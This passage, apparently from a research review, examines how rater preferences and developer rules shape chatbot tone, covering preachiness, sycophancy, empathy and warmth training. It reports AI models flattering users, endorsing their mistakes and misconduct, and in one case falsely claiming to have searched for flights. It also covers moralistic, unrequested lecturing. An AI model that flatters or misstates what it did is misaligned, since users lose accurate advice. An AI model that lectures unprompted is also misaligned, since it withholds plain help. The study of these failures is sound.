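The annotators also marked which words were condescending and which of seven types of condescension they showed. They agreed least (48%) on "authority voice", which includes advising people about their own situation. This type is the most like a chatbot's lecture, although the news stories described people to others rather than replying to them.

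Newer studies have measured how well annotators agree about chatbot answers themselves. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three annotators judged whether each of 300 answers suggested that the user had done something wrong, which is close to Mint's "judges the user". They agreed 75.2% of the time on average, and some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Praise doesn't seem much easier to identify. For *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), two researchers labelled whether each of 1,909 sentences contained praise, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.62.

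Raters sometimes disagree only because one of them missed something. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), researchers labelled phrases in which chatbots affirm or challenge a user's statement. One annotator often missed a phrase and later agreed that it counted. Contractors might therefore agree more often if they had to highlight the preachy sentence instead of only giving a score.

Highlighting wouldn't help when raters disagree about the relationship between writer and reader. Wang and Potts note that condescending speakers assume they have higher status than the listener, who rejects that assumption. The same words can be friendly between friends and condescending from a customer to a shop clerk. Their condescension classifier scored 0.684 with the preceding text and 0.650 with only the quoted words, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A contractor rating a simple explanation of blood thinners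 may not know whether a patient or a pharmacist asked for it.

These figures suggest that a reward model could learn to recognise blatant lecturing from contractors' scores, but that those scores would be inconsistent for borderline remarks such as "Only do this on locks you own."

### What developers' written rules say

OpenAI has had rules against preachiness since the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed default behaviours that included assuming the best intentions and not trying to change anyone's mind. According to a summary by FavTutor, that version also required models to keep refusals to a sentence and never be preachy. By September 2025, OpenAI had changed how its models handle refusals, aiming to make answers more helpful and more transparent about safety limits.

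In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave examples of answers that break its rules. In one, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, and the unacceptable answer lists only reasons to adopt. OpenAI objects to its "overly moralistic tone". The answer contains none of Mint's warning phrases. It is moralistic mainly because it leaves out the case for breeders, so deleting phrases wouldn't fix it.

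In another example, a user asks whether it is okay to enjoy reading erotica with his wife. The unacceptable answer calls it a personal choice but says it is important to consider how such interests fit his values. OpenAI labels this judgemental, discouraging and unhelpful. The acceptable answer says it's perfectly okay and mentions consent and comfort without implying that either is lacking.

The rules still allow moral judgements. Models should usually stay neutral on contested moral questions, but say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the acceptable answer provides one but adds, unasked, that his regime killed millions. OpenAI evidently doesn't count every such remark as preaching. It also wants its models to be willing to "respectfully disagree" with users. OpenAI says an August 2026 update clarified how models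 should handle false or unsupported premises.

Anthropic also addressed preachiness in its public instructions for Claude. According to Business Insider, Anthropic told Claude in the May 2025 system prompt to assume that users with ambiguous requests were acting legally and in good faith. If Claude wouldn't help, it was not to explain why, because explaining "comes across as preachy and annoying". Instead, it was to offer an alternative if possible, or otherwise keep the refusal short.

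This is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's 2022 preference for refusals that give reasons. An explanation can seem open to one reader and preachy to another. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred refusals with a reason to refusals without one, so if Claude never gave reasons, it could seem evasive instead of preachy. A short reason that doesn't speculate about the user's motives might avoid both problems.

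A written rule doesn't guarantee that users will find a model's tone acceptable. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of how well 16 models followed their developers' rules, found that OpenAI's models did relatively well at avoiding judgemental refusals. Within months, OpenAI was responding to complaints that GPT-5.2 Instant was preachy.

### Losing warnings along with the lecture

The main objection to training against preachiness is that some warnings and disagreements are warranted. If a user describes crushing chest pain and plans to sleep it off, "I urge you to call an ambulance" is good advice. But it contains one of Mint's listed phrases, tries to change the user's mind and gives an opinion the user didn't ask for. A sensible contractor would probably make an exception, but one who applied the definition literally would give the answer a low score.

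Malihe Alikhani, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, told Business Insider that chatbots designed not to sound judgemental can seem supportive "in a very flattened, affectless way". She warned that users may think they are getting nonjudgemental empathy from a system designed to avoid anything confrontational. Such a chatbot would display acceptance even when a caring person would object, so its accepting attitude would be performed.

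The test results for GPT-5.3 Instant give this worry limited support. The table shows what share of answers to deliberately difficult prompts complied with OpenAI's content rules.

| Topic | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Sexual content | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Nonviolent crime | 83.2% | 92.1% |

OpenAI reports that it saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm when it tried the new model with users. On a test of health conversations, the new model scored 10.1 percentage points lower on deciding when to ask for more information before referring someone for care, and 4.0 points higher on expressing doubt when the uncertainty couldn't be resolved. If cutting unnecessary caveats had also removed necessary ones, the score for expressing doubt should have fallen. OpenAI doesn't say what caused any of these changes, and the two models differ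 in more than tone.

Tone and disagreement can be separated, at least in principle. "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin, because together they raise the risk of serious bleeding" is a firm warning with no comment on the reader's character. "It is important to remember that responsible people check with their doctor" sounds like a lecture and leaves out the danger. A developer who penalised only the second kind of sentence would lose very little useful content.

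Softening the tone doesn't necessarily change how an answer affects people. Fortune (2026) quotes Cinoo Lee, co-author of a study of chatbots that side with users too readily, as saying that delivering the same content more neutrally "made no difference" to the results. The effect depended on what the chatbot told people about their actions. The study toned down approval, not criticism, but it suggests that the greater risk is in dropping the disagreement.

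If contractors give only one score for preachiness, a model can improve its score by wording a warning or correction more respectfully or by leaving it out. Contractors could instead give one score for tone and another for whether the answer includes the warnings and corrections the user needs. An answer that left out the danger of mixing ibuprofen and warfarin would then lose points even if it was polite.

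## Agreement and flattery

A chatbot that never disagrees with people will rarely sound preachy, but it may only be telling them what they want to hear. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Someone who shares a business plan with a mistake in the sales forecast may enjoy being told it is "really well thought out" and click thumbs-up before finding the mistake. That user probably took the praise for the chatbot's honest view, and might have rated the reply differently after recognising it as flattery.

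### What Anthropic's preference data rewarded

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked at whether raters preferred replies that agreed with them, using Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The crowdworkers rated replies to prompts they had written themselves, so any agreement or disagreement was with the rater.

The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, empathetic, funny or "authoritative and assertive". Two features concerned agreement. One was which reply better matched the preferences, biases and beliefs the user had stated, and the other was the same for those the user had only implied. The researchers then predicted the crowdworkers' choices with a formula much like the Bradley-Terry model:

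P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are about equal. Each α is the weight of that feature in the crowdworkers' choices. The method is Bayesian and starts by assuming each weight is probably close to zero, then moves the estimate away from zero only as far as the data justify.

The formula, which used 23 features that people can name, correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out comparisons. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, which was trained on the same data and used the full text, predicted about 72%.

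The chance that raters preferred a reply changed by no more than about 6 percentage points with any single feature, such as empathy, truthfulness or agreement. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, although being authoritative was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful replies, other things being equal.

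An effect of 6 points means that a reply with more of the feature wins 56% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. If agreement and truthfulness both had this weight, a true reply that contradicts the user would tie with a false one that agrees, because the weights would cancel out.

Some of the effect of agreement may not reflect sycophancy, because the questions put to GPT-4 grouped preferences with beliefs. A recipe for a vegetarian should match their preferences, but a reply to someone who thinks vaccines are dangerous should not match that belief. The formula has a separate feature for relevance, which should account for part of the effect of matching preferences. The labels also came from GPT-4, and nobody asked the crowdworkers what attitude they perceived. They may have felt flattered, or they may have thought that a reply they agreed with was correct.

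### Persuasive answers that confirm a mistake

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people and reward models would choose a false answer that agrees with the user over a true one. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that you have to wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person. In each prompt, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reply was either a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, or a convincing argument that the user was right. To make the argument as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

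The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates how much the model favors agreement, because the sycophantic reply included arguments and the bare correction gave no details. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it above the sycophantic reply. But on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 was most likely to accept as true, the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

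Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies to a misconception, one sycophantic and the other a correction with an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so the sycophantic replies weren't flattering them. When they chose the sycophantic reply, it was probably because they found its argument persuasive and couldn't check it, much like the annotators who missed errors in confidently worded answers.

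Reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 this way, the model became more likely to praise an argument because the user liked it, and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the researchers found some sycophancy before this stage, so raters' choices can't be the only cause. When they instead used the reward model from this training to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated fewer of the user's mistakes.

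### The GPT-4o update

Users' votes played a more visible part in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the updated model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, on 2 May, added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

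The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes give them 0.4 and 1.0. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.68. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70, even though the individual scores haven't changed.

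Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who chatted with the model to judge how it came across, said that it "felt" slightly off. But they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

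The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI measures such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If users vote for flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in the trial.

This is one of the clearest known cases of users' ratings changing a chatbot's attitude, but the evidence for it is OpenAI's own account. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish a comparison with the same update without the votes. The votes also do not show whether users thought the praise was sincere or recognized it as flattery and liked it anyway.

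Developers can also deliberately train models to flatter users. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said developers had done this through RLHF after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

### From GPT-5 to the models of 2026

OpenAI soon faced the opposite complaint. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users found it cold, and OpenAI restored the older model for paying users. It also made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Seven months later, it was removing unrequested reassurance such as "you're not broken" from ChatGPT's answers. Users evidently disagree about how much warmth they want, and it may be hard to train a model to be warmer without also making it more likely to agree with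 users.

Sycophancy still varied considerably between models in 2026. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had ten models respond to 20 real workplace or personal conflicts. The same ten models then rated the answers from 1 to 7 on six statements, such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective." GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 averaged above 4.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, and GPT-5.4 was in between. Answers about personal conflicts scored higher than those about work.

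These scores are only a rough guide. One of the six statements is that the answer "aligned with my point of view", so a model also scores higher for agreeing with a user who is right. The raters were AI models, which had not used the scale quite as people did in an earlier part of the study. A model may also behave differently in a chat app than through the interface developers use, as *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports.

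### How often models side with the user

Disputes between people rarely have a correct answer that a rater could look up. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy in such cases, draws on the sociological idea of "face", the self-image a person wants others to accept. A chatbot can protect a user's face by praising them or by avoiding a correction they need. It can also protect their face by contradicting them, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you."

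*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases and the models did in about 87%. The paper reports such gaps as models affirming users 48% or 49% "more" than people do, but its charts show that these are differences in percentage points. A relative increase of 49% would raise the rate from 39% to only 58%.

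The 87% covers only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which for the typical model were 885 of 3,027. Models may express approval more readily than disapproval, and take no position when they would otherwise reject the action.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Gemini did so in 18% and Qwen in 79%. The models had to answer with a bare verdict, so polite wording can't explain this result. In one case, the poster had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. In the top reply, a Reddit user said that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to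 clean up "commendable".

### How people rate an answer that takes their side

In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues compared answers that affirmed the user with answers that said the user was in the wrong. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a single answer. In the third, they had an eight-round conversation with a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives.

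The table shows the estimated effect of an affirming answer, compared with a disapproving one, on scales of about seven points.

| What participants rated | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
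| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants preferred the affirming answers and were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour after receiving them. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. The affirming answers were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

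The experiments don't show how affirmation compares with tactful, balanced advice. In the third experiment, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being affirmed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge they had no neutral condition, but say people often took neutral answers as approval. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

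In the second experiment, half the participants read answers labelled as a person's, and half read the same answers labelled as an AI's. The human label raised ratings of quality by 0.64 points and of moral trust by 1.09, but affirmation changed people's view of the conflict just as much with either label. Peters and colleagues' experiment with feedback had a similar result.

### Whether flattery passes for an honest view

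The moral trust scale measures sincerity fairly directly. Its six items include whether the adviser is truthful, is genuine and has integrity, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). People who received affirming answers gave higher scores, so on the whole they seem to have taken the affirmation as sincere. But the scale also covers being considerate and having goodwill, and the researchers don't report the items separately, so an adviser could score higher for kindness without seeming more honest.

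Many participants called the affirming model "objective" or "fair", or said it had given an "honest assessment". People who had talked to it mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the disapproving model. So they didn't consider the flattering model especially objective, but its flattery didn't make it seem biased either.

In the second experiment, affirmation affected people more if they considered the adviser objective. This fits the idea that flattery works best when people take it for an impartial opinion. But the researchers measured perceived objectivity and did not vary it, so people may instead have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them.

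The results were more lopsided in political conversations, where participants noticed a chatbot's slant mainly when it went against them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people, most of whom discussed subjects such as gun control with a chatbot. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, the researchers instructed some chatbots to validate participants' views and others to question them. Participants considered the chatbots that agreed with them unbiased and those that challenged them highly biased, although both kinds were slanted by design.

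The third experiment separated the effects of validation and facts by having some chatbots present one-sided facts and others only agree or disagree. The facts were the main reason people's views became more extreme, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. A rating based on enjoyment would therefore reward validation even when it did little to persuade anyone.

People can miss sycophancy even when they have a less sycophantic chatbot to compare with. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most couldn't tell the chatbots' response styles apart, and they rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability. Yet many could describe chatbots they had used elsewhere that contradicted themselves to keep agreeing with them.

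### When users notice

People trust a chatbot less when its flattery becomes obvious. Yu and Rau had 1,003 people read about conflicts and rate answers that ranged across five levels, from critical to effusive. Participants also rated their agreement with statements about the assistant's motive, such as "This AI assistant seemed to be siding with me just to please me". Agreement rose with each level, most sharply between mild support and strong praise. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive answers and fell once the answers became sycophantic.

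In Sun and Wang (2025), *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and either praised the user or stayed neutral in tone. Participants then rated how artificial, insincere or designed to please the chatbot's messages seemed. The researchers reversed these ratings to get an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

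| Tone | Presented both sides | Adopted the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic when it came with praise and more authentic when it didn't. Trust followed the same pattern to the extent that it depended on authenticity. Each of the four averages is uncertain by about 0.2 points, so neither difference is convincing alone, but the reversal between the conditions with and without praise was statistically significant (p = 0.033).

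If users object to the praise but not to the agreement, training on their ratings could remove phrases like "That's an excellent point!" and leave a model that agrees just as often in a neutral tone. The model would seem more honest without being so.

Obvious flattery can still be more popular than candour. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with versions made objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On five-point scales, the ordinary version had the highest average satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26). The objective version scored 3.76 and 3.73. The ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic on standard tests, so its high scores fit Yu and Rau's finding that people trust moderate support most. But participants felt more satisfied and more respected with the strongly sycophantic version than with the objective one.

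Some people also value validation after recognising it as sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who decided its feedback was meaningless because it would validate anything, and some who lost confidence in their work when they realised its praise had been flattery. Others said the validation had helped their mental health. Similarly, Yu and Rau found that in conflicts over personal relationships, the most effusive answers seemed warmer than the merely sycophantic ones.

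Raters can reward agreement even when they don't think it is an honest view. Their trust seems to depend heavily on whether they think it is honest, but their enjoyment depends on this less, and they may give a thumbs-up out of either trust or enjoyment.

Raters may also vote before they notice the flattery. A user may believe one compliment about a business plan, but will eventually become suspicious if every plan gets the same compliment. This could help explain why users who tried the GPT-4o update liked it, although OpenAI had decided by the end of the first weekend that something was wrong. The Decoder also mentions an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, in which users at first gave good ratings to some conversations that had undermined their ability to make decisions. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should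 help with the business plan, because the user will later see that the forecast was wrong, but someone who followed advice not to apologise to a friend may never find out that the advice was bad.

Raters could get the missing evidence sooner if they saw how the chatbot answers the other person in a conflict. *ELEPHANT* includes pairs of posts that describe one conflict from each person's point of view. A rater who read only the first answer might take "You were right to be upset" as a considered judgement. If the rater then saw the chatbot tell the other person the same thing, they would have good reason to doubt both answers.

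## Empathy, pleasantries and perceived sincerity

A rater who sees a chatbot's answers to both people in a quarrel can tell if it flatters both. Sympathy is harder to check, because a chatbot can tell everyone who is ill that it is sorry without contradicting itself. Raters can only judge whether the concern seems genuine and is worth the extra words.

### Physicians and ChatGPT on Reddit

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that verified physicians had answered on a Reddit forum. Health professionals then compared ChatGPT's reply to each question with the physician's, without knowing who had written which. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 45.1% of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

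The evaluators also rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies as good or very good in quality, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. ChatGPT's replies were much longer, which left more room for both sympathy and medical information, so the result may reflect more than a reward for displayed concern.

The setting also favoured ChatGPT. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers, and might write quite differently to their own patients. The evaluators were among the study's authors, as EBSCO's *Physicians vs. AI Chatbots* mentions, and were not patients.

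The raters may also have guessed which replies came from ChatGPT. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines, three evaluators recognised at least 69 of 70 chatbot replies. The physicians did better overall, although their replies had a median of 77 words and the chatbot's had 186, so longer replies don't always do better.

Newer models still do well on empathy compared with physicians on Reddit. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors gave more negative empathy ratings to physicians' replies than to replies from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 did worse than Gemini.

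### The same replies with a different author

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused 65 of these questions. Each of their 1,454 participants read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants that a physician had written the reply and others that a chatbot had, regardless of who had actually written it. The table shows the average empathy ratings.

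| Actual author | Labelled as a physician's | Labelled as a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's replies scored about 1 point higher for empathy than the physicians' replies, whichever label they carried. Labeling a reply as a physician's raised its score by about 0.3 points, whether ChatGPT or a physician wrote it, so ChatGPT's replies with the physician label scored highest.

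To find out what made the replies seem empathetic, research assistants rated each one for 13 features without knowing who had written it. ChatGPT's replies contained more reassurance, more validation of the patient's feelings and more praise for seeking help. They also contained more biomedical information and clearer steps to follow, and seemed far less rushed (1.11 against 2.42 on a three-point scale). Participants may have taken some of this extra effort as a sign of care.

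One of the questions shows how a reply's content can convey concern. A 28-year-old was terrified of having an untreated narrowing of the aorta after reading that people with the condition live to 35 on average. ChatGPT called the anxiety understandable, described the condition and suggested seeing a cardiologist and perhaps a mental health professional. The physician also expressed sympathy but, unlike ChatGPT, dealt with the fear directly, explaining that the figure came from people who never get treatment and that the patient probably had none of the complications that cause early death.

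The label effect is strong evidence that readers judge more than the words. Length, information and tone can't explain it, because the text is the same under both labels. "I'm sorry you're going through this" reports a feeling, so a reader who doubts that the writer has feelings has more reason to discount it than to discount a list of symptoms.

However, the physician label also implies medical training. The label raised trust by 0.36 points for both kinds of reply. It raised perceived quality by 0.25 points for ChatGPT's replies and 0.12 for the physicians'. Some readers may have felt better cared for because they thought an expert had considered their case. Labelling some replies as written by a person without medical training would help separate the effect of presumed expertise from that of presumed feeling.

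The groups were also unequal in size, with 978 participants in the physician-label group and 476 in the chatbot-label group. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't name the stated author. If people given the chatbot label failed this check more often, those who remained may have been unusually attentive to the label.

Ruben and colleagues describe a similar result from Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024). When people didn't know who had written a reply, they felt more heard if it came from a chatbot than if it came from a person. But they felt less heard when they learned that a chatbot had written it than when they learned that a person had.

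A blind comparison hides this effect because evaluators can give a chatbot's sympathy the credit they would give a person's. Ordinary preference data can also hide it, even though raters know that an AI wrote both answers. If knowing this lowers both scores equally, the discount cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. Raters could find both chatbots less sincere than a person and still choose the more sympathetic answer, and the reward model would learn only that raters prefer sympathetic answers. The discount would affect the comparison if raters applied it more heavily to sympathetic answers than to plain ones, but Ruben and colleagues found no significant evidence that its size depended on which reply people read.

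### Sympathy that people know is simulated

People can also like an AI's expressions of concern without believing the concern is real. Huang, Xu and Hong (2026), in *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, told 51 people at the start that a chatbot's emotional replies came from an algorithm and weren't genuine empathy. Participants then read 12 scenarios, such as a bereavement or a dream job offer, and chose between unemotional, moderately emotional and deeply emotional replies. The researchers kept the replies as similar as they could in length and amount of advice.

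Participants gave the unemotional style an average satisfaction rating of 4.96, compared with 7.98 for the moderately emotional style and 7.96 for the deeply emotional one. Ratings of the deeply emotional style varied more. Nine people who had said beforehand that they preferred deep emotion switched to moderate, often because the strongest replies could seem exaggerated or artificial. Fourteen people moved towards deeper emotion, and nobody moved to the unemotional style.

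This is better evidence than Ayers and colleagues' study that raters reward the concern itself. However, the participants were only imagining the events, and all of them noticed that the replies formed a scale from unemotional to deep. The result also suggests that readers can find a reply satisfying when they know the feeling is simulated, as long as the feeling isn't overdone.

### Human-like tone in preference data

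In most preference data, however, the preferred answers sound slightly less like a person. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured human-like tone in more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate whether a text s is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

HumT(s) = log{[P(He said s) + P(She said s)] / P(It said s)}

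"Hello!" gets a positive score for human-likeness because people say it far more often than things do, while computer code gets a negative score. In all five preference datasets, preferred answers had lower average scores, by about 4% in PRISM and 1–2% in the others. For greetings in PRISM, preferred answers scored about 3% higher, but this difference was not statistically significant.

These differences are small, and the answers differed in more than tone. In one pair, a user asked a chatbot how old it was. The losing answer was "i am 30 years old", and the winning answer was that it was an AI. The user may simply have objected to a false statement. In another pair, one answer was only an offer to help with some code, while the other explained what to do.

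A human-like tone isn't the same as warmth. Cheng and colleagues measured warmth separately, by comparing how likely a text is to come from a friend or mentor rather than a stranger or enemy, and found a correlation of only 0.45 with human-like tone. Preferred and rejected answers differed by about 1% or less on this measure. But it may be a poor measure of empathy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with people's judgements of which of two replies was more empathetic. It agreed with them only 31% of the time, while GPT-4o agreed 78% of the time.

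Length matters here too. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) scored answers by how closely they resembled human writing, a broader measure than tone. The scores only weakly predicted preferences in three datasets. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, the scores predicted preferences at or below chance.

### Insincere or merely long

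To test tone more directly, Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B to sound less human-like, using 500 pairs of answers in which the preferred one had the lower HumT score. 492 people in the United States then each compared five pairs of answers from the original and modified models, and three people judged each pair. The modified model won 40% of the comparisons and the original 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

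Participants could explain their choices. Some who preferred the modified model found its answers "less wordy" or "more to the point". For example, the original began an answer about cheap flights with "I'd be happy to help", which the modified model left out. Others objected to the original's attitude. After reading a reply to a parent who had to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, one disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things". Another called it patronising for AI models to pretend to care.

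The comments show that some people perceived insincerity and others mainly noticed the length. They don't show which complaint was more common, because commenting was optional and the researchers didn't report how often people gave each reason. Some participants also preferred the original model because it seemed friendly and less robotic. The bereaved parent might have welcomed the sympathy that the participant disliked.

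Removing pleasantries doesn't necessarily make an answer more honest. The modified model's answer about flights included an almost certainly false claim that the model had searched for the cheapest ones. The participant who commented on this pair mentioned only that the answer was less wordy.

### Training models to be warm

Developers who want a warmer chatbot can train it directly on warm examples. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* to see what else would change. The training examples weren't based on raters' preferences, so the study shows what can happen when a model learns to write warmly, but not whether people's ratings make models warm.

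The researchers define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, so warmth is an attitude that users attribute to the model. They collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Human raters judged the trained models to be warmer.

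| Test | Increase in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

With adjustments for the model and test, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models was 11.9 points. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistake. In the researchers' example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model expresses sympathy and then agrees.

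The rewriting instructions in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) may help explain this. They told GPT-4o to preserve every fact, but also to offer reassurance, validate feelings and sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend". A model trained on the results could learn to reassure people even when the facts are not reassuring. People's ratings could also encourage this, because readers may take disagreement for coldness. Yu and Rau found that critical replies seemed the least warm of their five levels.

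Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect to 6.99 points. Asking three of the models to be warm, without training them to be, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

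The most important control used the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold style. The three models trained on these replies (Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o) had error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower than the original models. The preprint reported this control for only two models. The final version added GPT-4o and a caveat that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. Its title also changed, from the claim that warmth training "makes" models less reliable to the claim that it "can reduce accuracy".

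### Whether the warmth caused the errors

A direct, concise style might improve accuracy and hide damage from the training itself, so a cold rewrite isn't a neutral comparison. Shi and colleagues therefore added a control that used the original replies. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations in the same way and trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had used.

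| Model | Training replies | Trivia | Common falsehoods | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Warm | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Original | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Warm | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Original | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Warm | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The average loss was about 6 points with either kind of reply, so for these models the conversations themselves seem to have caused most of the loss. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because long, general chats are too unlike the short factual questions in the tests.

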